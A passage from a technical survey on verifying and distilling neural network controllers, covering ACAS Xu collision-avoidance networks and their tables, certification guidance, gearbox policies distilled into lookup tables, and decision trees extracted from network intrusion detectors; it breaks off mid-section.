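These results are weaker evidence against the networks than they appear, for two reasons. First, the count gives a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn the same weight as a turn to the wrong side. Second, some mismatches may come from changes to the table after the networks learned it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the networks as prototypes trained on an early version of the table, and the tables that Boniol and colleagues used have ten values of τ, while the networks have nine.

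A network's departures from the table can also be improvements. The table has entries only at grid points, while a network accepts any numbers and interpolates between those points. *Reluplex* reports that this smoothness sometimes lets a network outperform the table. Approval of the table will not cover that improvement.

### Properties of a single advisory

Much of the work on verifying these networks concerns properties of a single output, such as that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A verification program takes the range of inputs that fit this description and tries to prove that the network advises a turn for all of them. Researchers used Reluplex to check ten such properties on the early ACAS Xu networks.

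Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the tables themselves. Six hold wherever they apply, including the one about an intruder straight ahead. The other four fail on at least two of the five tables, although Reluplex had proved several of them for networks. The researchers looked up each counterexample in the original table and confirmed it was a real violation.

The networks satisfied properties that the table they were meant to copy does not, which is the reverse of the transfer failure that usually worries reviewers. The two checks differed in scope, since the network proofs covered only some of the 45 networks and the table checks covered every state on the grid. Still, a reviewer who had taken a proof about a few networks as evidence about the whole system would have been wrong. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the list of properties should define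 what the system ought to do.

Even if every property about single advisories held, the aircraft could still collide. For example, a controller could satisfy the property about an intruder straight ahead by advising left one second and right the next, and the drone would weave along its original line and hit the intruder. Ruling out a collision requires analyzing the closed loop. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives such an analysis for simplified, notional systems. For the original 45 networks, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had a proof covering every starting position.

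### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply that proof. They made assumptions that favor the networks: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone's sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions are much harder, but a real system should at least be safe under these. An encounter counts as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation engineers call a near mid-air collision. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range. The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

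The method starts with all possible collision states and divides them into about 1.27 million groups by relative position, speeds, heading, last advisory, and whether vertical separation is changing. The program then processes each group separately.

1. It computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
2. It divides that earlier region into small cells by rounding positions, speeds and headings.
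3. It runs the networks on each cell and keeps the cells in which they would have given that advisory.
4. It repeats the process from the cells that remain, one second at a time.

If no cells remain, no path can lead to that group of collisions. If the program reaches a state outside the networks' range, it has found a path from a legitimate start to a collision.

The program finds such paths for networks that receive rounded inputs. Bak and Tran then run the original networks from each starting state without rounding. If the collision disappears, they halve the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision under the original networks.

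Bak and Tran usually found collisions under the original networks within a minute. In one encounter between a slow drone and a fast intruder, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone cannot get out of the way in time. They suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another, a fast intruder is behind the drone, which is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network advises a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

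Because many of the failures involved slow drones, Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In that range, they proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs never has a collision. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks, with the drone flying at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof covers only speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, far faster than most drones fly. It applies to networks that receive rounded positions, speeds and headings, so an operator relying on it has to fly with the rounding step in place. It also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in half a second, so the proof would not detect a pass between two checks. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to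 continuous time.

Rounding the inputs makes a network much like a table, because the number of possible inputs becomes finite. A program can then run the network on every input without having to analyze its internal arithmetic. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposed this method for properties of single advisories, with a rounding that preserves the grid points of the original table. The resulting proofs apply to the deployed system if it rounds its inputs in the same way.

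### What random simulation missed

Engineers originally tested the compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic maneuvers. They estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000, but they could not tell from the simulations whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own ideal conditions, with starting states drawn uniformly at random. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same height and 100 with changing vertical separation.

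| | Same height | Vertical separation changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in any simulated collision, feet per second | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest drone in a collision found by working backwards, feet per second | 881.6 | 964.1 |

At 0.07 collisions per batch, a reviewer who ran a single batch of 1.5 million encounters with changing separation would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. Larger samples would not have helped much at higher speeds, since 150 million simulated encounters of each kind produced no collision with a drone flying faster than 452.3 feet per second.

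The rates depend on how Bak and Tran drew the starting states. Real traffic isn't uniform, so the rates don't predict how often a drone would collide in service. But they show that a long record of safe simulations gives little evidence about the rare states in which a system fails, as with the 50 perfect games of toy Pong.

Engineers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions if it prevents many more. The measure would not distinguish the encounter from behind, where the advice created the danger, from one where the advice came too late.

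### Whether the table fails in the same encounters

Bak and Tran compared the networks with rounded and unrounded versions of themselves, not with the table. The study therefore shows that the networks are unsafe, but not that the table is safe. Flying the same encounters with the table in control would show where the fault lies. If the table avoids the intruder, the error arose in training the networks, but if it also steers into the intruder, the networks copied the table's fault. The test would take little computation, since it needs one lookup per second and an encounter lasts a few minutes at most.

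Some of the evidence points to copying errors. In a collision that Bak and Tran traced over 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, so the number for its direction jumped from −180 degrees to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump caused errors in networks they trained on a simpler system, and they propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump. A table can avoid the problem by storing the same entry for −180 and +180 degrees.

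In the encounter with a slow drone and a fast intruder, the networks advised a turn, but their range was too short. A table with the same range might fail in the same way. For the intruder that approaches from behind, the closest published check on the tables is a proof by Boniol and colleagues. It shows that all five tables advise clear of conflict when an intruder approaches from almost directly behind and flies no faster than the drone. The proof does not cover the collision that Bak and Tran found, because that collision involved a fast intruder and a slow drone.

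### Keeping the table where the proof fails

If the table is the agreed standard, designers can keep it in the places where a network departs from it. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) propose such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring grid points of the table. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that everywhere inside it, the network gives one of the advisories that the table gives at the corners. If the proof succeeds, the network will handle that box. Otherwise, the designers store the table's entries for the box in what they call a safety net. In flight, a small program uses the table if the current state lies in a stored box, and the network if it doesn't.

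The condition is slightly weaker than exact agreement. In 87% of boxes, all the table's advisories are the same, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the rest, a boundary between two advisories runs through the box, and the network may switch between them anywhere inside it. Near those boundaries, the hybrid and the table can give different advisories in the same state, so the drone's path can differ depending on which one it follows.

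To save time, the proofs run in two stages. A fast program called DeepPoly first estimates the range of the network's outputs over a whole box. Its estimate is never too narrow but may be too wide, so each box is marked either "proved" or "unknown". This stage took about 15 minutes for all the boxes. Reluplex and another exact solver then checked the unknown boxes, which took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

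Those times are for a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed τ at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. Including every speed on the grid would give 121 times as many, or about 36.8 million, and the exact solvers would need most of a year at the same rate. They justify the fixed speeds as usually the worst case, since the advisories are similar if an aircraft flies more slowly. Bak and Tran's results give reason to doubt this, because in their simulated collisions at equal height the drone averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, which is well above either fixed speed.

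Within the restricted problem, only a small share of the space needed the table, though the published figures differ. Damour and colleagues report about 4 kB of failed boxes for each of the two network shapes they selected. They store each box in 24 bytes, so that is roughly 170 boxes, or fewer than 0.1%. For the original ACAS Xu networks, they report 974 kB, or about 13% of boxes. Christensen and colleagues, summarizing the same work, say that one of the best networks agreed with the table at 95.4% of points and needed 162 kB of stored table, while the other agreed at 95.8% and needed 39 kB. At 24 bytes per box, those sizes would be 2.2% and 0.5% of boxes.

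The memory saved is harder to establish. Christensen and colleagues put the networks in these hybrids at about 122 MB and 218 MB, while Damour and colleagues give 4 GB for the full table. This would be a reduction by a factor of about 33 or 18. However, a network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,300 parameters, which take up 53 kB at four bytes each. The parameters of 45 such networks should therefore take up 2.4 MB, but the figure given for networks of this width is 122 MB, about 50 times as much. On any of these figures, the networks take up nearly all of the hybrids' memory, and the stored pieces of table very little.

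### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built and published complete hybrids for two simplified systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They run each network on every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store every point where the two differ. This method uses no solvers. They train and test on the same data, which is sensible here because the task is to reproduce a known, finite table, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

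| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the hybrid | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues say the hybrids reduce storage by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. They compare the hybrids with a full ACAS X table of 4 GiB, but the hybrids cover much smaller systems. HCAS, for instance, fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, with a list in grid order. The list's size follows from the number of grid points because it does not need to store their coordinates. Both hybrids are larger than this list. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink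 the VCAS hybrid to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and warn against treating the sizes as estimates for a certified system.

The hybrid always gives the table's advisory at grid points. Real aircraft are almost never on a grid point, so the system rounds each state to the nearest one. Within its range, the hybrid therefore behaves exactly like a table read the same way. Every claim about that table, including claims about whole encounters, also holds for the hybrid. The hybrid also has all of the table's faults, so if the table turns a drone back into the path of a fast intruder, the hybrid will too.

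This result depends on how the table is read between grid points, and accounts of ACAS Xu differ. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate the scores between neighboring points, and they call their own use of the nearest point a deliberate deviation. A safety claim based on simulations of an interpolated table would not automatically hold for a hybrid that uses the nearest point, because the two could disagree near a boundary between advisories.

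### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues remove the network and encode each table as a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that it stores identical branches only once. Each grid state becomes a string of 30 bits, and the diagram tests the bits one after another until it reaches an advisory. Large regions of the table have the same advisory, so many branches are identical. Testing the bits in a better order also makes the diagram smaller, and for one table it reduced the number of nodes from 902,180 to 483,638.

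The finished diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the table itself and about 0.5 MB for the nine corresponding networks. Boniol and colleagues ran the generated program on every table entry, and it always gave the same advisory as the table. On four small embedded computers, the program was on average 25 to 70 times faster than the networks.

Part of this saving comes from storing only the best advisory and leaving out the costs. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the costs from each one before choosing an advisory, so the diagrams work for only one intruder at a time. For that case, the reviewed artefact and the deployed one give identical advisories at every grid state, so the question of transfer no longer arises. These results weaken the original argument for using networks, which was that nothing else would fit on board.

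### How hard it is to prove that two models are equivalent

ACAS Xu allows exact comparisons because it has few inputs and a finite table. In general, how hard the comparison is depends on the kinds of model involved.

Two decision trees are easy to compare because each leaf covers a box of inputs. A program checks every pair of leaves, one from each tree, for overlapping boxes. If two overlapping leaves give different actions, the trees differ, and any input in the overlap will show the difference. Otherwise, the trees are equivalent. Two trees with 385 leaves each, the size of the Atari Pong tree, have about 148,000 pairs, which a computer can check in well under a second.

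The problem becomes much harder if one of the trees is replaced with an ensemble, a collection of trees that vote. Deciding whether a tree and an ensemble ever disagree is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the models. A classic puzzle called satisfiability helps explain why. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values of the variables that meet all the conditions at once. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list.

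An ensemble of trees can encode a puzzle with m conditions. It has one small tree for each condition, which votes yes if the condition is met, and m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is m, so the ensemble answers yes only if all m conditions are met. A single-leaf tree that always answers no disagrees with this ensemble on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for comparing trees with ensembles would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. A neural network can compute the same vote, so comparing a tree with a network over yes-or-no inputs is at least as hard.

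NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular comparisons may be manageable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better methods and hardware have made leading solvers for one common class of NP-hard problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. For ACAS Xu, a program can try all 450 million grid states, though adding one more input with 40 levels would raise the number to 18 billion.

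### What aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its guidance on machine learning in 2024 as a concept paper, Issue 02. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance is that developers should verify first the trained model and then the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, against the requirements. Developers should also set quantified limits on how the model will perform on inputs that were not in its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that a complete sweep of the grid meets these objectives for a hybrid, because the table is the requirement and the sweep tests every grid point. This argument holds for the grid points, but using the nearest grid point for inputs that fall between them needs its own justification.

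A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Its drafts separate the work into two cycles. In the first, developers train a model and check it against its requirements. In the second, they implement an exact description of the trained model on the aircraft's computer and check that the implementation replicates the model. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) gives the main aim of the second cycle as semantics preservation, which means that the model on the final hardware must compute what the trained model computed. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies an interim draft to an object detector, following the same stages, and notes that the text may still change.

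The requirement exists because conversion can unintentionally alter a network. Training software exports the network in an exchange format, and other software imports it for the target computer. During this process, the weights may be rounded, or some multiplications may be done at lower precision to suit a particular chip. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a small change in the arithmetic can reverse their order. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of semantics preservation for both the draft standard and EASA's guidance, and examines whether exact replication can be demonstrated.

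In September 2025, that paper described ED-324 as a draft yet to be published. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming, citing it as AS6983. EASA was then consulting on its Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* has already used the joint group's unfinished work to set out a structured safety argument for ACAS Xu.

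The second cycle compares the trained network with the network on board, but compares neither with a table or a tree. A team that reviewed a tree extracted from a network would still need evidence that the network meets its requirements, and further evidence that the converted network behaves like the trained one. The hybrids need the second kind of evidence too, because their stored exceptions are the points where a network went wrong on the computer that ran the sweep. If the aircraft's processor rounds differently, the network may give a wrong advisory at a point that is not on the list, and the system would use it. Developers can prevent this by running the sweep on the converted network with the same arithmetic the aircraft will use.

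## Powertrain control, where the reviewed table is what runs

ISO 26262, the international standard for developing safety-related software in road vehicles, makes no provision for machine learning. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) therefore rule out putting a neural network in a car's control software, but they use one during development. The network learns when to change gear, a decision tree imitates the network, and the researchers turn the tree into a lookup table for the control software. Engineers review the same table that the software uses to choose gears, so their approval doesn't have to extend to the network.

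### Learning to change gear

The network controls an automatic transmission. Every half second, it receives the vehicle's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal, and it picks a gear. Laflamme and colleagues trained it in a commercial simulation, where a simulated driver works the pedals to follow a prescribed speed curve. The reward for each half second is

R = −α × |prescribed speed − actual speed| − fuel used,

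where α sets how much a speed error matters compared with fuel. Many different policies earn similar rewards by trading one against the other, so the researchers worked with 34 trained networks.

The researchers judged each policy on a standard American driving cycle by its fuel economy and its speed faults. A fault is counted when the car stays outside a narrow band around the prescribed speed for more than a second, and the official test allows ten. The benchmark was the simulation's own gear-shifting map, which its makers had tuned for fuel economy.

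Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn a table directly by trial and reward. This took too long because each entry had to settle separately, and someone had to choose the table's divisions by hand in advance. The table also gave no sensible output for states missing from training. A network generalizes between similar states, and a tree fitted to it chooses the divisions automatically, so the network is useful even though it never controls a car.

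To fit the trees, the researchers recorded each network's choice of gear at every combination of 100 values per input, a million states in all. They spread the states evenly so that the trees would also fit situations that had not come up in training. Some combinations, such as a high road speed with the engine barely turning, hardly occur in practice, so agreement on this grid would be a poor estimate of agreement in ordinary driving. That matters little here, because the researchers tested each tree by letting it drive.

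### From tree to table

For each network, Laflamme and colleagues fitted trees with depths from 1 to 20. From a depth of about 9, the trees' fuel economy stayed close to that of the networks. Shallower trees varied much more, and a few beat their networks by chance.

A program turns a tree into a table by splitting each input's range at every threshold the tree uses for that input. An input with N thresholds has N + 1 intervals, and the number of cells in the table is the product of these interval counts over all inputs. Each cell lies inside a single leaf of the tree, so the table and the tree give the same gear in every state.

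The researchers followed one tree of depth 3 through the whole process. It has two thresholds for road speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so its table has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. Many entries repeat, so the table reduces to seven rules.

| Road speed, km/h | Engine speed, rpm | Pedal position | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.45 | Up to 2,091 | Any | 2 |
| 20.45 to 39.54 | Up to 2,091 | Any | 6 |
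| Up to 39.54 | Above 2,091 | Any | 3 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to 3,667 | Up to half | 8 |
| Above 39.54 | Above 3,667 | Up to half | 5 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to 3,485 | Over half | 6 |
| Above 39.54 | Above 3,485 | Over half | 4 |

Deeper trees can produce much larger tables. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 thresholds, and if all 63 are spread evenly over the three inputs, the table has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 entries. At depth 9, the table can have up to a million entries, one for each state on the sampling grid. Trees deep enough to reliably match the networks' fuel economy may therefore produce tables too large for anyone to read.

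### What each conversion costs

On the driving cycle used for training, the three controllers performed as follows.

| Controller | Fuel economy, miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Benchmark map | 38.76 | 8 |

Replacing the network with the tree reduced fuel economy by 12%. The tree kept only about a quarter of the network's gain over the benchmark, but it followed the speed curve without a fault. If the network were deployed instead, a reviewer who had approved the tree for its perfect speed record would be wrong about how well the car follows the curve.

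The table chooses the same gear as the tree in every state, but the original simulation consults it every two milliseconds, whereas the tree chose a gear every half second. Laflamme and colleagues ran the table in that simulation and plotted its speed and gears over time. They don't report fuel economy for this run, so the second conversion's effect on it is unknown.

Laflamme and colleagues found a fault by reading the table. Above 39.54 km/h, with a light pedal and a fast engine, it selects fifth gear. During the driving cycle, the tree shifted down to fifth while the network and the benchmark both stayed in eighth. They suggest that an engineer could change this entry to eighth gear and test whether the policy improves. The tree's losing state in toy Pong was a false alarm for the network, but here the same kind of copying error is a real fault because the table controls the gearbox. Correcting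 the entry would therefore correct the car's behavior.

A reader can also see that the table never selects first gear, so the car pulls away in second. Another possible problem is that, below 20.45 km/h, the table selects second gear up to 2,091 rpm and third above that. If shifting to third brings the engine speed back below 2,091 rpm, the table immediately selects second again, and the gearbox could alternate between the two. The benchmark map avoids this more easily because the current gear is one of its inputs.

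Both the network and the tree changed gear much more often than the benchmark. Laflamme and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which leaves out the driver's comfort and wear on the gearbox. They suggest limiting the number of shifts in a given time. Reviewing the table makes the omission from the reward easier to notice but does not correct it.

The researchers also ran the policies on ten other driving cycles without further training. Trees of depth 6 performed much like their networks, while trees of depth 3 generally used more fuel and varied more. All the policies did worst on the two cycles with the most high-speed driving. One of the ten, a city cycle, is part of the training cycle, so it is a weak test of unfamiliar conditions. None of these policies has yet controlled a real car. Deploying the reviewed table ensures that the approval applies to the model in use, but the engineers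 still need evidence that the table works on the road.

### Correcting an existing map

A newer method begins with a map that already works. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the map that sets how much air a diesel engine takes in. During training, a network adds a small correction to the map's output and is rewarded for lower soot and nitrogen oxide emissions and for steadier boost pressure. The engineers then calculate the network's correction at each grid point of the map, add it to the stored value, and remove the network.

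The corrected map cannot reproduce every variation in the network's output between grid points. Kampmeier and colleagues therefore expect it to perform slightly worse than the network would, and accept this in return for a map that engineers can explain. They tested the method on a production control unit connected to a simulated engine. Starting from a deliberately poor map, the method produced one that closely resembled the manufacturer's. Because the corrections are small, a map that needs large changes may need several rounds.

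### Two controllers that balance a pole differently

A tree and a network can succeed at the same task while putting very different demands on the machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) show this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* with a student project on balancing a pole on a cart. Their network can apply any force between −3 and 3 units. They copied it into a tree of depth 7, which has at most 128 leaves, each with one fixed force.

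To collect training data, they let the network drive while adding random noise to its actions, so that it had to recover from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra input, which they call pole urgency:

urgency = pole angle + K × rate of change of the angle,

where K is a constant. A pole leaning right but swinging back quickly needs a different push from one leaning right and still falling. With this input, the tree can separate the two cases in one test, whereas a tree that tests angle and speed separately needs many.

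The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, and the network also earned the full score. But the network held the pole almost vertical with small, smooth forces, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The difference arises because each leaf of the tree applies a fixed force. Holding the pole still near the vertical requires a small, continuously changing force, and usually no leaf has exactly that force. The pole drifts until it crosses a threshold, and another leaf pushes it back.

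Al-Tamari and Kadour report a swing of about ±0.5 radians, which contradicts their statement that it stays within the failure limit of ±0.209 radians. The ±0.5 figure is probably a mistake, since the runs lasted the full 1,000 steps. They also describe the swing as mathematical proof that the motion stays bounded, but 50 successful simulations do not prove this for every starting state.

The reward is one point for each step the pole stays up, so it doesn't measure how the controller keeps it up. A reviewer could correctly conclude from the scores that both controllers balance the pole in the tested runs, but claims about wear, comfort or energy need separate measurements. The heat lost in a simple electric motor, for example, grows with the square of its force. A controller that alternates between forces of +1 and −1 loses 100 times as much heat as one that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1,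 although the average force is zero in both cases. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the tree's rapid switching could wear out real hardware, and suggest smoothing its output. A wear estimate based on the tree would be far too high if the network ran instead, and engineers who measured wear on the network and then installed the tree would get an estimate that was far too low.

### Running the surrogate and the network together

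Designers who want both the network's performance and the approval given to the tree might install both models and let the tree override the network. The effect depends on when the tree overrides it. Suppose reviewers have approved a tree for the warehouse robot, including the rule that the robot never accelerates when an obstacle is nearer than two metres. The table compares two ways of combining the models in four states.

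| State | Tree | Network | Tree overrides every disagreement | Tree overrides only broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | Accelerate | Accelerate | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Obstacle at 5 m | Coast | Accelerate | Coast | Accelerate |
| Obstacle at 1.5 m | Brake | Accelerate | Brake | Brake |
| Obstacle at 1 m | Brake | Coast | Brake | Coast |

When the tree overrides the network in every disagreement, the robot always does what the tree would have done. Every claim about the tree then holds for the robot, including claims about whole deliveries, but the network has no effect on what the robot does. In the collision-avoidance hybrids of Christensen and colleagues, the network is meant to save memory, but it saves none because the robot has to run the whole tree at every step to detect disagreements.

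When the tree overrides only actions that would break a rule, the network still chooses all the others. It can accelerate with an obstacle 5 metres away, which may be why it delivers parcels faster. The reviewed rule holds in every state, including states that no test covered, provided that the sensors measure the distance correctly and the tree itself obeys the rule, so no fidelity score is needed. However, the robot coasts towards an obstacle 1 metre away, where the tree would brake. Coasting does not break the rule, so the tree does not override it, and the reviewers' approval of the tree's braking does not apply.

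The reviewers could strengthen the rule to "always brake when an obstacle is nearer than two metres". The robot would then match the tree in three of the four states. Each added rule makes the robot behave more like the tree, and if the rules fix the action in every state, the robot again behaves exactly like the tree. The network can improve the robot's performance only in states where the reviewers have left a choice.

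As with ACAS Xu, rules about single actions do not rule out a collision. The network might approach an obstacle so fast that the robot cannot stop even if the tree starts braking two metres away. With the tree alone in control, the robot might never collide because it would always slow down earlier. Mixing the two controllers can therefore cause a collision without breaking the reviewed rule.

A stronger override can prevent this. Suppose the reviewers can identify all the safe states, meaning those from which the robot never collides if the tree stays in control. Before each action, a program works out every state that the network's choice could lead to. If all of them are safe, the network acts, and otherwise the tree acts. From a safe state, the tree's action always leads to another safe state, so a robot that starts in one never collides. This requires a reliable model of how the robot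 and everything around it can move. Even then, the guarantee covers only collisions, not other claims about the tree, such as how quickly it completes a delivery.

### A statistical guarantee for the distilled policy

Engineers often have no such model and have to learn one from data. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a trained network's runs to learn a simplified model of its environment together with a simplified policy. The method groups the environment's continuous states into a finite number of discrete states (512 to 65,536 in their experiments) and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one discrete state to another. Because the model is finite, a program can calculate the probability that the simplified policy fails in it.

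The calculation is useful only if the model resembles the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues measure the resemblance by running the simplified policy in the real environment and recording how well the model predicts each next state. The average error is the transition loss L, which lies between 0 and 1. With high confidence, the average gap between the failure probability in the model and in the real environment is at most

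γ × L / (1 − γ), plus a small sampling error.

Here γ is a discount factor, which gives later failures less weight. The paper's formula requires about 33,400 steps for a sampling error in L of 0.01 at 99.5% confidence. The average is over states that the simplified policy visits, so the gap can be larger in rare states.

The bound relates the simplified policy's behavior in the model to its behavior in the real environment. It does not cover the original network, and Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantees are "only valid for" the simplified policy. They compare that policy with the network only by average reward over 30 runs. To extend a failure probability to the network, an engineer would also have to bound how often the two policies choose different actions during a run, as in the first section.

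Even for the simplified policy, the published losses are too large for the bound to limit the probability of failure. A follow-up paper, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), improves the training method and distills policies up to ten times faster. It sets γ to 0.99, so L would have to be below about 0.0101 for the bound to fall under 1. The smallest reported loss, for a lunar lander, is 0.131, which gives a bound of 13. For cart-pole, the calculated failure probability in the model is about 3.2%, but the loss of 0.400 gives a bound of about 40. The reported losses are upper estimates, and the true gaps may be much smaller.

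The follow-up also explains why engineers cannot simply measure the losses while the original network drives. The network needs the full real state to choose an action, but the simplified model keeps only the discrete state. The network can therefore act in the model only if it also runs in the real environment, so engineers cannot use the usual method of checking the model on its own.

Delgrange and colleagues add that distillation can make a policy more robust. The simplified policy treats all real states in the same group alike, while the network may act differently in two nearly identical states. Engineers who verify the simplified policy but deploy the network lose this advantage, because the network still has the erratic behavior that distillation removed.

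## Intrusion detectors whose faults showed up in extracted trees

An intrusion detector labels each traffic flow (one exchange of packets between two computers) as harmless or as some kind of attack. Many published detectors score above 99% on test data, but security teams hesitate to install them because they cannot see how the detectors classify traffic.

These detectors provide the best argument for reading a surrogate of a model that stays in use. Researchers usually take training and test data from the same recording. If every attack in the recording came from one computer, a detector that only recognizes that computer will score perfectly on both. A security engineer who reads a tree extracted from the detector may notice that the tree checks the computer's address. Knowing that attackers can use any address, the engineer can record attacks from another computer and run the detector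 on them. As with ORCAID's reflected rules, the tree only has to suggest what to test.

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program called Trustee for this purpose. Trustee works with any classifier, so some of the models below are not neural networks.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, Trustee works as follows.

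1. It runs the detector on a dataset, normally the training data, and records the answers.
2. It draws 30% of the flows at random, fits a decision tree to some of them, and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It adds another copy of each flow on which the tree and the detector differed, so that later samples contain these flows more often.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
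5. It prunes that tree to its ten largest branches, ranked by the number of flows each one classifies.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often, on average, with the other nine.

Step 3 resembles VIPER's correction of a tree's mistakes, but Trustee selects trees by fidelity rather than task performance. It also uses only flows from the dataset, whereas VIPER's trees reach new states by performing the task. A high fidelity score from Trustee therefore measures the tree's agreement with the original model on recorded traffic.

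For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with an F1 score, treating the detector's answers as correct. For each class of traffic, precision is the share of the tree's alarms that the detector also raises, and recall is the share of the detector's alarms that the tree also raises. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A score of 1 means that the tree and the detector agree on every flow tested, but a lower score does not translate directly into a disagreement rate.

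Step 6 guards against an unlucky sample producing a misleading tree. To see how often this happens, the researchers ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without step 6. Most of the trees agreed closely with one another, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of flows on average. Two trees that differ on 20% of flows cannot both match the detector on more than 90%, so comparing trees can expose a bad copy. However, ten trees that agree can still share a mistake, because Trustee fits them all to the same recording and prunes them the same way.

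### Three published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models and reported fidelity of at least 0.99 for each. The table covers three of them, and its last two columns give each detector's own F1 score against the true labels.

| Detector | Fidelity | Nodes before pruning | Branches shown to readers | F1 on original data | F1 on altered or new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
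| VPN detector (neural network) | 1.00 | 7 | 4 | 0.955 | 0.955 to 0.398 |
| Heartbleed detector (random forest) | 0.99 | 899 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| nPrintML (automatically selected model) | 0.999 | Up to 47 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.282 |

The VPN detector distinguishes traffic inside a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. Its input is 784 bytes from each session, and its designers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The extracted tree makes only three checks, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, yet it matched the detector on every test case.

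The tree first splits the traffic by whether byte 49 is at most 17. In the recording, all the ordinary traffic has an Ethernet header, which contains hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN traffic does not. The missing header shifts all the later bytes, so in most VPN samples byte 49 is the code for the transport protocol, either 6 or 17. In ordinary samples, it is part of a hardware address and is usually larger than 17. The tree therefore separates the two kinds of traffic by an accidental difference in how they were recorded.

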